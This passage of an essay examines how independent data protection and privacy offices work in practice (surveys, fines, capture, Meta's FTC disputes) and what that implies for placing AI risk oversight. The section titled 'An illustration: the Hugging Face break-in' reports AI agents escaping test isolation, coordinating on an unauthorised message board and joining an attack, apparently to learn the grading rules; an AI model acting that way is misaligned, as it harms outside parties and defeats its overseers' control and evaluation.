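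Bamberger and Mulligan's most practical remedy is to put privacy staff inside the teams that build products, which they found leading companies doing in both Germany and the United States. One German privacy officer sent a lawyer and a technical specialist to each project together. When a team wanted to track visitors to a website, the specialist could explain which kinds of cookie were a problem, and the two could write a requirement that programmers would understand and reuse.

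A few German officers preferred to keep their experts in one central unit because they thought the independence the law required would suffer if the people judging a project belonged to the business running it. In *The Modern Privacy Function*, Mulligan and Bamberger report the opposite worry among privacy officers in American federal agencies. One said that "you can't get in the tent if you are totally independent", and that someone outside it could do little to protect privacy while a project was taking shape. Mulligan and Bamberger conclude that the daily work needs both staff whom the business trusts as colleagues and a senior officer who takes part in the big decisions.

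A dedicated AI risk office would face the same difficulty, because engineers may stop telling it about problems if they expect it to report them. At the recruitment firm, the engineer who first noticed the gap might mention it to a colleague who works on the same model, but not to a separate risk office. A right to see the model's test results would not help the office find the gap if nobody had tested for it.

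### An illustration: the Hugging Face break-in

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 can illustrate how three typical departments might view the same event. This is a thought experiment, not an account of how OpenAI's staff responded. OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of many AI agents, which were supposed to be isolated. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), METR found that the agents had been communicating on an unauthorised message board and that hundreds of them joined the attack. They seemed to do so mainly to learn how the test was scored.

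A security department would probably ask first whether the agents still had access to anything and how they had got out. Its staff would stop the test, cut the connections and work with Hugging Face to find out what the agents had reached. Once the staff had closed the route the agents used, they might reasonably consider the most urgent part of the incident over.

Lawyers would ask whom the company had to notify, which records it had to keep, who might sue and what employees had known before the test. The last question turned out to be important because California considered the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026).

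A dedicated office would be more likely to start by asking why the agents had done it and whether other models would do the same. If the agents wanted to know how the test was scored, the problem might not be limited to cybersecurity tests, because any agent whose work is graded could have a reason to look for the grading rules. The office might therefore check the company's other tests for milder versions of the same behaviour, even where no agent had broken into anything.

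The message board shows how much the first question could matter. Security staff would see it as a failure of isolation, and the obvious fix would be to remove the agents' means of communicating. The dedicated office would also see it as a record of how the agents had come to cooperate, and would want to study it before anyone shut the system down and lost the evidence. Lawyers would want to preserve it too, but mainly because a court might ask for it.

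A good security chief would eventually ask about the agents' motives, and a good lawyer would want to know whether the problem could happen again. The choice of department would matter most in the first few days, when there were too few people to pursue every question. Senior managers could reduce its effect by deciding in advance that someone must investigate the agents' motives as well as how they got out, and by setting a date for a report to the board.

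## How independent data protection officers have been in practice

The German officers whom Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed had staff, seniority and regular access to the board, but many DPOs have much less. Regulators, a DPO association and a campaign group have surveyed the profession since the GDPR took effect, and a few court rulings and fines show what happens when a company ignores the rules on independence.

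### The regulators' survey

In 2023, 25 supervisory authorities jointly examined the position of DPOs, mostly by questionnaire. The EDPB's *2023 Coordinated Enforcement Action* (2024) reports that they contacted almost 62,000 organisations and DPOs and received 17,490 replies. Organisations sent 15,108 of the replies and DPOs only 2,382, so the results are mainly employers' accounts of how they treat their own DPOs.

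One authority collected 10,257 of the replies. To keep it from dominating the results, the EDPB calculated each percentage separately for each authority and then took the median. The drawback is that an authority with ten replies counts as much as one with ten thousand.

By this measure, 45.82% of DPOs worked full-time in the role, and about a third served more than one organisation. The GDPR allows part-time and shared DPOs, but not some of the extra work they had taken on. In the median country, 17% of respondents said that the DPO took part in decisions about processing personal data. A further 33% or so said that the DPO drafted or carried out impact assessments, which the organisation should do itself with the DPO's advice. If the recruitment firm's DPO wrote the assessment of the ranking model, nobody independent would be left to check it.

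A median of 13.82% of respondents also said that the DPO received instructions on how to do the job, which Article 38 forbids, and in eight countries the figure was above 20%. DPOs often had little contact with top management. The most common answer was that the DPO reported to it once or twice a year (45.64%), and in four countries at least 30% of respondents did not expect the DPO to report to it at all.

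Up to 15 authorities thought some DPOs probably had a conflict of interest, or saw other risks to their independence. One found law firms that served as a client's DPO and also defended the client in court over data protection. Another found an outside DPO who worked for both a company and the supplier that handled its data, although the company was supposed to check the supplier.

Only about 47% of the DPOs who had a budget controlled it themselves, and one authority worried that the others would hesitate to criticise the people who could cut it. Public bodies seemed to support their DPOs less than private companies did. In surveys of only private companies, 91% of respondents on average considered the DPO's resources sufficient, compared with 66% in surveys of only public bodies. Few authorities limited their surveys to one sector, so the gap is uncertain. Still, almost every public body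 is legally required to have a DPO, and that requirement evidently does not ensure that the DPO has enough support.

The EDPB nevertheless called the results encouraging. Ten authorities considered them positive or satisfactory, while four judged awareness and compliance low. About half of the DPOs had at least six years' experience. A median of 54% of respondents said the organisation followed its DPO's advice "very well", and another 36% chose "good".

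Employers may well have answered that question too favourably. They did less well on a more concrete question, with only about 35% saying that they always recorded their reasons when they rejected the DPO's advice. The EDPB also noticed that answers about compliance were generally more positive where an authority was formally investigating a few organisations than where it had sent a mass anonymous survey. The organisations under investigation may have been better run, but they also had more reason to say that they complied.

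### What DPOs told their own association

CEDPO based its spring 2024 survey on the regulators' questionnaire and added questions about pressure. Gaullier and colleagues report that 42% of the 1,120 respondents were in Germany and 36% in France. Of the in-house DPOs, 21% were attached to the highest level of management, 21% to the legal department, 15% to compliance and 6% to IT or information security. Just under half of all respondents had no budget, 26% had one but could not manage it independently, and only 24% had a budget they could manage independently.

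The survey's bleakest result, that only 33% of respondents had never been in a situation that compromised their independence, is worded too strongly. The question listed 19 difficulties, and some were ordinary frustrations, such as having no budget, which 36% ticked, and having managers who set a bad example on data protection, which 41% ticked.

Other items on the list were clearly serious. Managers had stopped 16% of the DPOs from working on a project just after the DPOs found that it broke the rules. They had forbidden 6% to contact the regulator or seek its advice, although the GDPR gives DPOs that right. About 4% discovered that management had altered their advice about a data breach without telling them. About 11 people (1%) found that someone had changed their negative impact assessment to a positive one while they were on leave and had left their name on it.

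On a second question, more directly about fear and pressure, 57% of respondents reported none of the situations listed and 41% reported at least one. A fifth had worried about their future in the organisation because of their work as DPO, 18% had feared a bad reaction or a sanction from management, 18% had received instructions on how to handle a case, and 9% had faced threats and pressure.

DPOs can contact the regulator if their employer does not respect their independence, but 50% said they would not consider doing so, while 48% said they would.

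### How far the two surveys disagree

In the regulators' survey, between 0% and 4.35% of respondents, depending on the country, reported that their organisation had dismissed or penalised its DPO for doing the job. The closest match in CEDPO's survey is the 6% who said that their organisation had penalised them, which is not much higher. CEDPO's 41% also includes DPOs who were only worried, so the gap between that figure and the regulators' doesn't show that employers were hiding a great deal.

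The same is true of several other questions that the surveys share.

| Question | EDPB, 2023 (median) | Gaullier and colleagues, 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DPO works full-time in the role | 46% | 40% |
| Organisation always consults the DPO on data protection issues | 23% | 15% |
| Organisation follows the DPO's advice | 54% "very well" | 36% "always" |
| Organisation always records why it rejected advice | 35% | 30% |
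| DPO receives instructions | 14% | 18% |
| DPO drafts or carries out impact assessments | 33% | 57% |

The DPOs give a worse account on every measure, though usually by only a few points. The large gap on impact assessments may partly reflect national habits, since many of CEDPO's respondents were German or French.

Even these pairs are only roughly comparable. Nearly half of CEDPO's respondents belonged to one of its member associations, and DPOs with a grievance may have been more likely to respond. But DPOs who had lost the job probably did not receive the questionnaire, so the survey could miss the worst cases. In the regulators' own data, 61% of organisations but 47% of DPOs said that the organisation followed the DPO's advice very well. Most authorities surveyed only one of the two groups, so this comparison is partly between different countries.

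It seems uncommon for companies to punish DPOs openly, and much more common for them to leave DPOs out of decisions. A company that wants to avoid unwelcome advice can consult the DPO late or not at all, without threatening anyone.

German DPOs had better access to top management than French DPOs. In Germany 94% could freely contact the board or senior management, compared with 73% in France. When they disagreed with a decision, 85% of the Germans could tell top management directly, while 52% of the French could do so without going through their own manager first. Yet 9% of the in-house German DPOs were attached to the highest level of management, compared with 30% of the French. A DPO in an ordinary department can evidently have good access to the board, at least where companies are used to the role. The Germans were also far more experienced, which may have helped.

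German law makes DPOs unusually hard to dismiss, but this does not seem to have made them less anxious. In Germany, 57% of DPOs had experienced none of the listed fears and pressures, compared with 60% in France.

### Pressure from marketing and management

The Austrian group noyb, which brings complaints against companies and campaigns for stricter enforcement, collected answers from more than 1,000 data protection professionals for its *DPO survey* (2024). The respondents were not a representative sample. 46% said sales and marketing staff pressed them to limit compliance, and 32% felt such pressure from senior managers. Most believed the GDPR had significantly improved how companies handle data, but 74% thought a regulator who walked into an average company would find relevant violations.

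The respondents thought fines influenced companies more than guidance did. About 67% said that a fine against their own company would push its decision-makers towards compliance, and 62% said the same of fines against other companies, while 46% said the EDPB's guidelines had no influence. These answers suit noyb's case very well, but they agree with what German privacy officers told Bamberger and Mulligan about fines and bad publicity more than a decade earlier.

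DPOs are less eager for punishment when it comes to their own working conditions. When CEDPO asked what regulators could do to improve these, the most popular choice, at 45%, was a formal letter to every organisation with a DPO explaining the role. Only 28% chose public penalties for employers who break the rules on DPOs. Some may not have wanted their own employer to be penalised.

A later survey from July 2025, published in noyb's *Evidence-based GDPR Optimisation*, covered 510 people after noyb excluded incomplete and irrelevant replies. Among those working for companies that decide how to use personal data, 82% said risk assessments lead to a predefined outcome. If that happened at the recruitment firm, the ranking model would pass its assessment whatever the DPO advised.

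That figure is better evidence of a widespread complaint than of how often assessments are rigged. The respondents came from noyb's newsletter and social media followers, and nobody examined the assessments. noyb also admits that the respondents' estimates of their working time added up to far more hours than is realistic for a week.

### What the law does about dismissal

An employer that wants to dismiss a DPO is unlikely to give the DPO's advice as the reason. In *Leistritz AG v LH* (2022), a German company had dismissed an employee who was both its head of legal affairs and its DPO. The company said it was restructuring and would outsource its legal advice and data protection services. Since the stated reason was not the employee's work as DPO, the case depended on Germany's stricter rule, which required just cause for dismissal.

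The CJEU allowed Germany to keep that rule, with much the same limits as it set in *X-FAB* the following year. These rulings leave much of a DPO's job security to national law. In a country without a rule like Germany's, a DPO who lost the job in a restructuring would have to persuade a court that the restructuring was a pretext. DPOs seem aware of the difference. In CEDPO's survey, 39% of the Germans but only 10% of the French thought the GDPR's existing requirements gave them enough support and protection. Outside contractors, who made up 28% of the respondents, are also vulnerable because a dissatisfied client can replace them when the contract ends.

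### Fines for conflicts and poor access

A company that breaks the rules on DPOs risks a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Actual fines have been far smaller. An Austrian company that ran a Covid testing laboratory paid €5,000 for making its managing director the DPO, according to Mondaq's *Austrian company fined for appointing MD as DPO*. Mondaq's *Conflict of interest and the data protection officer under the GDPR* reports that the Estonian authority added €5,000 to a larger fine against Asper Biogene because it had appointed a member of its management board as DPO.

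Belgium's authority has been one of the more active, issuing eight decisions about DPOs between April 2020 and August 2023. In one of the first, Decision 18/2020, it fined a company €50,000 because its DPO also ran compliance, risk management and internal audit.

The Berlin authority imposed a much larger fine of €525,000 on part of an e-commerce group. The Berlin DPA's *Conflict of interest of company data protection officer* (2022) explains that the company's DPO was also managing director of two firms in the group that handled customer service and orders for the company. He therefore had to check whether firms he managed himself were treating its customers' data lawfully. The authority issued a warning in 2021, found a year later that nothing had changed, and then imposed the fine, which was not yet final when it was announced. The authority counted the company's decision to keep the DPO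 for almost another year against it, so the penalty might have been lighter without the warning.

In March 2025 Norway's data protection authority, Datatilsynet, fined the telecoms company Telenor 4 million kroner, or roughly €350,000, after finding that it had not properly assessed its DPO's independence or established a direct reporting line from the DPO to top management. The investigation began after anonymous tips, according to GRC Report's *Telenor ASA Faces Sanctions for Deficiencies in Data Protection Officer Scheme*. The law firm Pearl Cohen writes in *Norway's privacy regulator issues fine for organizational GDPR breaches* that the DPO had no access to senior management for more than a year. In deciding on the fine, Datatilsynet took into account that it had identified no specific harm to anyone's privacy. Its annual report for 2025 lists the fine as under appeal.

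Telenor responded by ending its DPO arrangement. MLex's *Telenor faces Norwegian GDPR fine over privacy compliance failures* (2025) reports that the company did so after receiving notice of the case, and that it planned to reassess whether the law required it to have a DPO at all. A company that doesn't have to appoint a DPO can escape the rules on independence by abolishing the post, and strict enforcement gives it a reason to do so.

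Regulators probably see only a small share of such problems. An outsider can hardly tell from a company's website that its DPO never meets the board, and by early 2024 noyb had not seen an authority carry out an on-site inspection in any of the more than 800 cases it had brought.

### Combining the role with security, legal or compliance

Many DPOs have a second job in one of the departments that might own AI risk. In CEDPO's survey, 27% also worked in legal or compliance and 17% in IT or information security. *X-FAB* doesn't prohibit any of these combinations outright. Whether one passes the court's test depends a good deal on how senior the other job is.

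A head of security who also served as DPO would usually fail the conflict-of-interest test. The head of security decides which employee activities to log, how long to keep the records and whether software should scan employees' email. These decisions concern personal data, so a DPO would have to review them. A more junior security analyst who makes no such decisions might be able to hold both posts, but would then have to review their own boss's decisions.

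At Toyota's bank in Poland, the DPO worked as an IT auditor and security specialist and reported to the director of the security department, who also managed data processing. The bank insisted that the DPO was completely independent and that the placement "has only been an administrative issue", covering matters such as leave and pay. But a director who sets someone's pay has a good deal of influence over them. The regulator, UODO, fined the bank about 262,000 złoty (€60,000) for the placement (*Fine for Toyota Bank for improperly located DPO*, 2025). A Warsaw court dismissed the bank's appeal in September 2025 (UODO, *The Voivodeship Administrative Court dismissed the appeal brought by Toyota Bank Polska*, 2025).

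UODO also fined the bank about 314,000 złoty because its data protection records and impact assessment had left out its credit scoring, which sorted large numbers of customers into risk categories. It treated this omission as a separate breach. A security department could easily overlook credit scoring, but a DPO who reported to the board might have missed it as well.

A head of legal mainly gives advice, so the test in *X-FAB* might not always prevent him or her from also serving as DPO. The Article 29 Working Party warned that a conflict may arise if an outside DPO represents the organisation in court over data protection. An in-house lawyer who did so while serving as DPO would have to defend decisions that he or she should be criticising. The employee in *Leistritz* held both posts, but the court did not rule on whether they were compatible. An in-house lawyer who drafts commercial contracts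 and stays out of data protection disputes would be a safer choice.

**Head of compliance.** A DPO and a head of compliance both mostly check other people's work, but a head of compliance also runs internal investigations and whistleblowing hotlines, and so decides what information to gather about employees. The Belgian authority relied on this kind of reasoning in its 2020 decision. The company argued that its compliance, risk and audit departments only advised, but the authority held that whoever ran a department also determined how that department used personal data.

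A DPO with the power to approve AI systems that use personal data would have the same kind of conflict. The EDPB has noticed that some DPOs are taking on key roles under the AI Act and other new digital laws, and warns that this may worsen conflicts of interest and the shortage of resources.

### Proposals to cut back the duty

Some governments would like fewer companies to need a DPO. The original proposal for the EU's Digital Omnibus concentrated on parts of the GDPR other than the DPO requirement, and in late 2026 the member states were preparing to negotiate the final text. In *GDPR Omnibus*, noyb objects that instead of cutting paperwork, the European Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, restrict people's right to see their data and make it easier to train AI on personal data. Such changes would mostly affect what DPOs have to check, and only indirectly whether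 a company needs one.

Germany's plan to abolish its national duty to appoint a DPO would affect DPOs directly. Since late 2019 that duty has applied to companies where at least 20 people regularly work on automated processing of personal data. It also applies to companies of any size that must carry out an impact assessment.

Supporters of abolition argue that the number of employees is a poor guide to risk. A wholesaler with 20 office staff who process orders is unlikely to do much harm with its customers' addresses, but it has to employ or hire a DPO, while a similar company in most other EU countries does not. If many DPOs have no budget and little time, as the surveys suggest, the duty may also sometimes produce a DPO in name only, which could reassure managers who ought to be worried. Companies that value a DPO can still appoint one voluntarily, and about 14% of the replies to the regulators'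 survey came from organisations that said they had done so.

BvD objects that companies would keep all their other duties, and opponents can add two more arguments. The professionals in noyb's 2025 survey rated the rules on DPOs as rather useful and not much work, although noyb points out that most of them were DPOs and that their employers might disagree. Germany would also be cutting back a system in which DPOs seem to have unusually good access to senior management. Nobody has shown that the duty caused this, but Germany's long tradition of DPOs in ordinary companies may well have contributed.

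Abolishing the duty to appoint a DPO would also weaken the position of some DPOs who remained. German law gives the strong protection against dismissal at issue in *Leistritz* only to DPOs whom a company must appoint. A company that kept its DPO voluntarily could therefore dismiss them in a restructuring more easily than before.

For AI, the rule about impact assessments may be the more important loss. The recruitment firm would probably need a DPO under the GDPR anyway if it profiled applicants on a large scale, because ranking them is its core business. An engineering company that used the same model only for its own hiring might not, because recruitment is a support function for it. German law currently requires the engineering company to have a DPO because it must assess the model's impact on applicants. If Germany abolished that requirement, the company would still have to carry out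 the assessment, but it might have no DPO to advise on it.

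## Whether privacy offices came to serve the companies they checked

Companies rarely seem to punish a DPO openly, but a sceptic would say they seldom need to. The company chooses the officer, sets the budget and decides what counts as good work. An officer who wants to keep being invited to meetings learns which objections managers will tolerate. After a few years, the officer may sincerely believe that the job is to help the company launch products with less trouble. This is called capture, the process by which an office meant to check a company comes to serve the company's interests.

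If capture happens everywhere, it hardly matters whether AI risk belongs to security, to lawyers or to a dedicated office, since the same executives control all three. A captured office could even be worse than none. If nobody at the recruitment firm checked its rankings for fairness, a regulator who asked about them would find nothing and would probably keep asking. If the firm had a fairness office that approved every model, the regulator would find a job title, a policy and signed forms, and might stop asking. Policies, forms and offices that show obedience to a law without achieving its purpose are called symbolic compliance.

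### How company procedures come to define the law

The sociologist Lauren Edelman developed the main theory of how this happens. In *Working Law* (2016), she asked why American workplaces were still so unequal fifty years after the Civil Rights Act. *Privacy Law's False Promise* (Waldman, 2020) sets out Edelman's answer in stages, roughly as follows.

1. The legislature passes a vague law. The Civil Rights Act bans discrimination at work but doesn't define it or tell employers how to prevent it.
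2. The company's own staff work out what the law means. Personnel managers and in-house lawyers have the job of protecting the employer, so they treat the law mainly as a risk of lawsuits.
3. They create things that people can see, such as an equality policy, a diversity officer, training sessions and a complaints procedure. They also compare notes with their counterparts elsewhere, and companies end up with much the same set.
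4. Management goals start to shape these structures. Personnel managers began to talk about diversity in general, which could include dress and communication style as well as race and sex.
5. An employee who suffers discrimination has to complain to the company first, and the company's staff judge the complaint. Some employees give up. If one of them sues, much of the argument is about the procedure instead of the discrimination.
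6. Judges begin by mentioning the company's procedures, then treat them as relevant evidence, and finally accept their existence as proof that the company obeyed the law.

By the last stage, employers have in effect written the rule that the courts apply to them. Two Supreme Court cases on sexual harassment contributed to this. In *Meritor Savings Bank v. Vinson* (1986), the court suggested that a good complaints procedure could help protect an employer from liability. *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* (1998) made this a formal defence for employers that took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, if the employee unreasonably failed to use the procedure.

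Neither case required judges to accept an empty procedure, and the court in *Meritor* rejected the idea that having a procedure was enough by itself. The defence also has a sensible purpose, which is to give employers a reason to build a procedure that works. However, a judge can easily see that a procedure exists but may find it hard to tell whether it works. Edelman's examples, which can all look respectable on paper, include a policy that nobody enforces, a diversity officer with no power and a review board that rejects every complaint.

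The same thing could happen at the recruitment firm. Suppose a new law told it to take "appropriate measures" against unfair rankings. The firm might appoint a fairness officer, who would choose a test that compares the average scores of men and women because it is cheap and easy to explain. Other firms would copy the test. A few years later, a rejected applicant might show that the model gives lower scores to women who took a career break, and the firm's lawyers would reply that the model had passed the standard industry test. If the judge accepted this, the firms' own test would become the legal standard.

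### What Waldman found in privacy offices

Before his 2020 article, Waldman had reported that engineers understood privacy more narrowly than their chief privacy officers did. For the article, he also went to industry conferences and webinars, watched demonstrations of compliance software, and surveyed and interviewed privacy staff and the companies that sell them tools. Waldman's *Industry Unbound* (2021) draws on nearly four years of fieldwork in all, which included interviewing people at start-ups and at large and medium-sized technology companies, reviewing internal procedures, and watching people design products.

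He found that privacy staff often talked about risk to the company when the law was concerned with risk to the public. Eleven of the 13 compliance professionals he asked agreed with a New York executive who said that "we document everything so we have a log when someone comes after us". Staff also described privacy impact assessments as a way to spot lawsuits and investigations instead of harm to customers.

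At two companies, the assessment had been reduced to a small chart on the engineers' desks. In an interview with Solove, Waldman said that engineers at one of them were told to "just check 'no'" in every box, to indicate that their work posed no privacy risk. The privacy staff and lawyers who wrote the chart said they had to make things easy for engineers who didn't understand privacy. Former Google employees described similar reviews to Waldman, and one recalled a manager saying that "privacy checked the boxes, so we can go ahead".

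Regulators sometimes accept thin evidence too. When the FTC settles a privacy case, it often requires the company to hire an outside assessor every two years. The assessor can start from what managers say, whereas an auditor gathers evidence independently, though many people call these assessments audits. Waldman read a redacted copy of Google's first assessment. It concluded, in words that closely followed the FTC's order, that Google had a process for identifying privacy risks. The evidence it cited was Google's answers to the assessor's questions.

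The public may be even easier to reassure. Waldman cites research by Joseph Turow and colleagues, who found that more than half of Americans surveyed thought a company with a privacy policy did not share their information with anyone. A privacy policy only describes what the company does with data, which can include selling it.

Waldman's evidence is good on how compliance work can become hollow, but weaker on how often it does. He met many interviewees at conferences or through other interviewees, and several of his best examples come from one or two companies. Some of his evidence for the last of Edelman's stages is also weak. He says the FTC came to treat privacy seals, which websites buy from a certification company, as a sign of compliance. His example is a case against the retailer Toysmart in which the FTC mentioned Toysmart's seal. But the seal can't have protected Toysmart much,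 since the FTC was suing it, and the FTC later sued the certification company for skipping the yearly checks it had promised. Waldman says the process is incomplete in privacy law, and that it was too early to assess it properly.

### Officers who lose, officers who agree and offices for show

Waldman's examples describe three different problems, and a company could have one without the others. Suppose the recruitment firm wants its ranking model to use applicants' social media posts. One privacy officer might advise against this in writing and lose the argument. Another might suggest a clearer notice to applicants and consider the matter settled. At a firm where the office exists for show, an engineer would tick "no" on a form and nobody in the privacy office would think about it.

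The GDPR's protections can help most when officers lose arguments. In *Industry Unbound*, Waldman describes managers who move money away from privacy, isolate the privacy department, place its staff under bosses who stifle them, or use threats to silence them. A former chief privacy officer in Chicago told him, "We really serve two masters: the regulators and our bosses." He was also told that an officer who went too far with the chief executive could find the office shut out of important decisions. Job security and a direct route to the board would make it easier for such an officer to keep objecting, though the pressures DPOs report show that these protections often fall short.

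Job security does little for an officer who has adopted the company's view, because no manager wants to remove that person. Waldman spent more than a week with the privacy team at a medium-sized technology company. The team was busy, seemed to care about its work, and produced many reports, policies and reviews. Almost all of this work aimed to give customers more choice and control, for example by making privacy policies easier to read. One review that the team called comprehensive covered only the products' privacy policies, consent buttons and cookie notices. Yet the staff described privacy in much broader terms when they explained why they had gone into the field. When Waldman asked about the mismatch, they defended the work.

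He suspects that repeating narrow tasks had led the team to equate privacy with those tasks. That may be right, but American privacy law has long relied on telling people what a company does and getting their consent, so the team may have just been following the law. In that case, a better law would change their work even if their office and boss stayed the same. They may also have decided that readable policies were the most they could get.

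A privacy office that exists only for show needs a different remedy, because the problem is that outsiders accept its forms without checking the products. A regulator could pick 20 forms on which engineers ticked "no" and inspect those products. If several of them tracked people's location, the forms would lose their value as a defence, and the company would have a reason to fill them in properly.

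These problems can also lead to one another. An officer who is always overruled may stop raising objections, and the company may then stop sending the officer anything but forms. The office's paperwork can then look much like that of an excellent office whose advice everyone follows.

### The case for privacy programmes

Solove, who calls Waldman's book provocative and accepts many of its criticisms, still thinks that many privacy laws and programmes are generally a good thing. Waldman concedes that a fair complaints procedure can give people a real hearing, and that many privacy staff push hard for customers. Even talk of risk to the company can help, since a fine of up to 4% of worldwide revenue gets a chief executive's attention in a way that customers' dignity may not.

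Paperwork can also hurt the company that produces it. The lawyers whom Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed tried hard to keep findings about cyberattacks out of writing, which would make little sense if documents were harmless. A form on which an engineer answered "no" to every question protects the company only until someone shows that the engineer knew the answers were wrong.

Bamberger and Mulligan make a stronger case for privacy offices in their interview with Solove. They argue that the best officers maintain ties outside the company, follow what regulators, campaigners and customers expect, and explain it to senior managers. The company includes these officers in important decisions because it needs this knowledge, and their outside ties make them more independent.

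Bamberger and Mulligan also want privacy staff inside the business units, and they praise this as the "managerialization" of privacy. Waldman uses the same word for the stage at which business goals take over the law. Both describe privacy work becoming part of ordinary management, but they disagree about whether this changes management or privacy work more. They may disagree partly because Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed mostly respected senior officers, while Waldman spent more time with engineers and junior staff.

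But they also disagree about outside pressure. The officers in Bamberger and Mulligan's study had influence largely because their companies feared fines and bad publicity. In a later article, *Privacy, Practice, and Performance*, Waldman argues that internal programmes weaken this pressure over time, because regulators who rely on companies' expertise lose the ability to threaten them and lawmakers come to equate privacy law with hiring a chief privacy officer. He notes that more than fifty American proposals for new privacy laws were similar, combining rights for individuals with internal compliance.

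If he is right, a privacy office gradually weakens the source of its own influence. But the similarity of the proposals shows only that lawmakers like internal compliance, and they could have copied the GDPR because they thought it worked. Several officers also told Waldman that they would welcome clearer and more specific rules, because they could then tell their executives that the company had no choice. An officer fully captured by the company would have little reason to want such rules.

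Waldman's remedies became more radical. In 2020 he wanted truly independent audits, executives who sign for their company's privacy programme, and a right for individuals to sue. He also suggested judging business units by results, such as whether a product collects only the data it needs. By the time Solove interviewed him about the book, he could see no way for an internal programme to hold a company to account. He wanted regulators to have access to internal documents and monitor companies directly.

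### Facebook under federal orders

Facebook gives a rough test of these views, because the FTC ordered it to set up much of what reformers recommend. Its parent company, now called Meta, had agreed to an earlier order on its privacy practices in 2012. That order relied on outside assessments and didn't prevent the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which Facebook shared the data of as many as 87 million users with the British political consultancy, which used it to build psychological profiles of voters (Smalley, 2026, *Meta on the spot for $25 billion under New Mexico privacy ruling*). Waldman, citing the government's complaint, writes that Facebook was able to lie routinely to the FTC in the assessments because they relied on its own managers' statements.

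In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept a stricter order, which took effect in 2020. The order required a privacy committee on the board, compliance officers with some protection from management, certifications by executives and an outside assessor. On paper, this gave Facebook's compliance officers some of the independence that the GDPR gives a DPO, and it made executives answer personally for what they certified. Waldman welcomed the certifications but was unhappy about the assessor, who in his reading could still work entirely from documents that Facebook supplied.

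By 2023 the FTC was also dissatisfied. It accused Meta of misleading parents about its protections for children, which Meta denies. According to MediaPost's *Court Revives Meta Challenge To Proposed FTC Privacy Restrictions*, the FTC proposed barring Meta from using children's data to target advertisements or feed its algorithms, and from launching new products until an assessor confirmed that its privacy programme had no weaknesses. The FTC evidently trusted the assessor more than Waldman did, since it wanted to give the assessor something close to a veto over new products.

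The dispute then shifted from what Meta had done to what the FTC had the authority to do. In November 2023 Meta sued, arguing among other things that the FTC cannot constitutionally be both investigator and judge, as KSL's *Meta cannot delay FTC from reopening privacy probe, court says* reports. In March 2024 a federal appeals court refused to halt the FTC's proceedings, writing of Meta's five constitutional arguments that "None has a likelihood of success" (Mehrotra, 2024). At an FTC hearing that November, Meta's lawyer said that the company vigorously disputed the facts, but that the FTC had no authority to change the order even if they were true (FTC hearing, 2024). The FTC decided that it had that authority.

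In May 2025 the appeals court gave Meta a partial victory, ruling that a provision in the 2020 order allowed a lower court to hear Meta's challenge (MLex's *Meta's US constitutional challenge to reopening 2020 privacy settlement gets revived* (2025)). By November 2026 Meta's lawyers were telling a judge in Washington that his court, not the FTC, had exclusive control of the settlement (Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*).

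More than three years after the FTC made its accusation, the two sides are still arguing about who may decide the case. Meta is entitled to argue this, and it has won one round. But because of the delay, the case has produced little evidence about the offices the order created. If Meta did mislead parents, its compliance officers might have objected and been overruled, agreed with the company, or never heard about it.

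### Automated reviews at Meta

*Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) draws on company documents to describe a change in how Meta checks new products. Previously, human reviewers had to approve a feature before it could reach billions of users. Under the new system, the product team fills in a questionnaire and in most cases gets an instant decision from an AI system, which lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team then confirms that it has met these requirements. People still review some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk, but the product team decides when to ask for a human review. Meta expected to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments.

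Michel Protti, Meta's chief privacy officer for product, told staff that the company was "empowering product teams" and simplifying decisions. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions, that people would still handle new and complex issues, and that it audited the automated decisions. It also said it had spent more than $8 billion on its privacy programme (TechRepublic's *Meta's Automating 90% of Risk Assessments, 'Creating Higher Risks' Says Former Exec*). But the documents showed that Meta was also considering automating decisions on sensitive subjects, including AI safety and risks to young people.

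Meta's case strongly supports the sceptics. Current and former employees told Allyn and Bond that FTC oversight had made privacy reviews compulsory since 2012. Meta could keep holding reviews while leaving most of the judgment to the people who wanted to launch the product, and the executive in charge of privacy recommended this arrangement. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, pointed out that the company judges product teams partly on how fast they launch. He said that earlier self-assessments had sometimes turned into box-checking that missed significant risks.

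Another, innocent explanation is that a reviewer who has to approve every wording change on a settings page has less time for a feature that shows strangers where a teenager lives. Katie Harbath, a former Facebook policy official, told Allyn and Bond that people can only do so much, and that automation could reduce duplicated work if people kept a check on it. The objection that AI can't judge such risks has also weakened since 2025, because the models have improved so much.

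The main problem, though, is that even a better AI reviewer would depend on the product team's answers. If a team doesn't realise that a feature could expose children to strangers, or would prefer not to mention it, the system has little information about the risk. Meta could measure how much this matters by giving human reviewers a random sample of the automated cases and access to the products, then counting the serious risks that only the people found. Its audits may do something like this. If Meta published the results, outsiders could judge whether automation had sped up the reviews without weakening them.

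According to the documents, Meta's headquarters in Ireland would keep control over decisions about products and data in the European Union, where the law is stricter. So the change may have left Meta's European users with more human review than its American users. This fits what German privacy officers told Bamberger and Mulligan about the importance of outside pressure.

### What the states won in 2026

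American states had more success against Meta in 2026 than the FTC did. In September a New Mexico jury found that the company had wilfully lied 26 times, including about its outside investigation of app developers after Cambridge Analytica (Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*). Meta had presented that investigation as part of the remedy for the scandal, so the finding is close to what Edelman's theory would predict. In October a judge set the penalty at $25 billion. The case was mainly about the scandal and what Facebook told the public afterwards, so it is poor evidence of how well the 2020 order worked.

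In August 2026 Meta also agreed to pay $17 billion to settle a case joined by nearly every state and territory. The states accused it of hiding findings that Facebook and Instagram were addictive, and of collecting data from children under 13 in breach of federal law. Smalley (2026), in *Meta pledges to overhaul kids' safety protections*, reports that Meta agreed, among other changes, to limit users under 18 to two hours a day, block them from the apps between midnight and 6 a.m., and hide "likes" from them.

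Outsiders can check compliance with these rules more easily than with the FTC's order, which matters for capture. The FTC mostly told Facebook whom to appoint and what to certify, and an outsider can't easily tell whether a board committee asks hard questions. But anyone with a teenager's account can check whether Instagram opens at three in the morning. A company would have to be much more brazen to comply with that rule only symbolically, though it could still fail to identify which users are teenagers.

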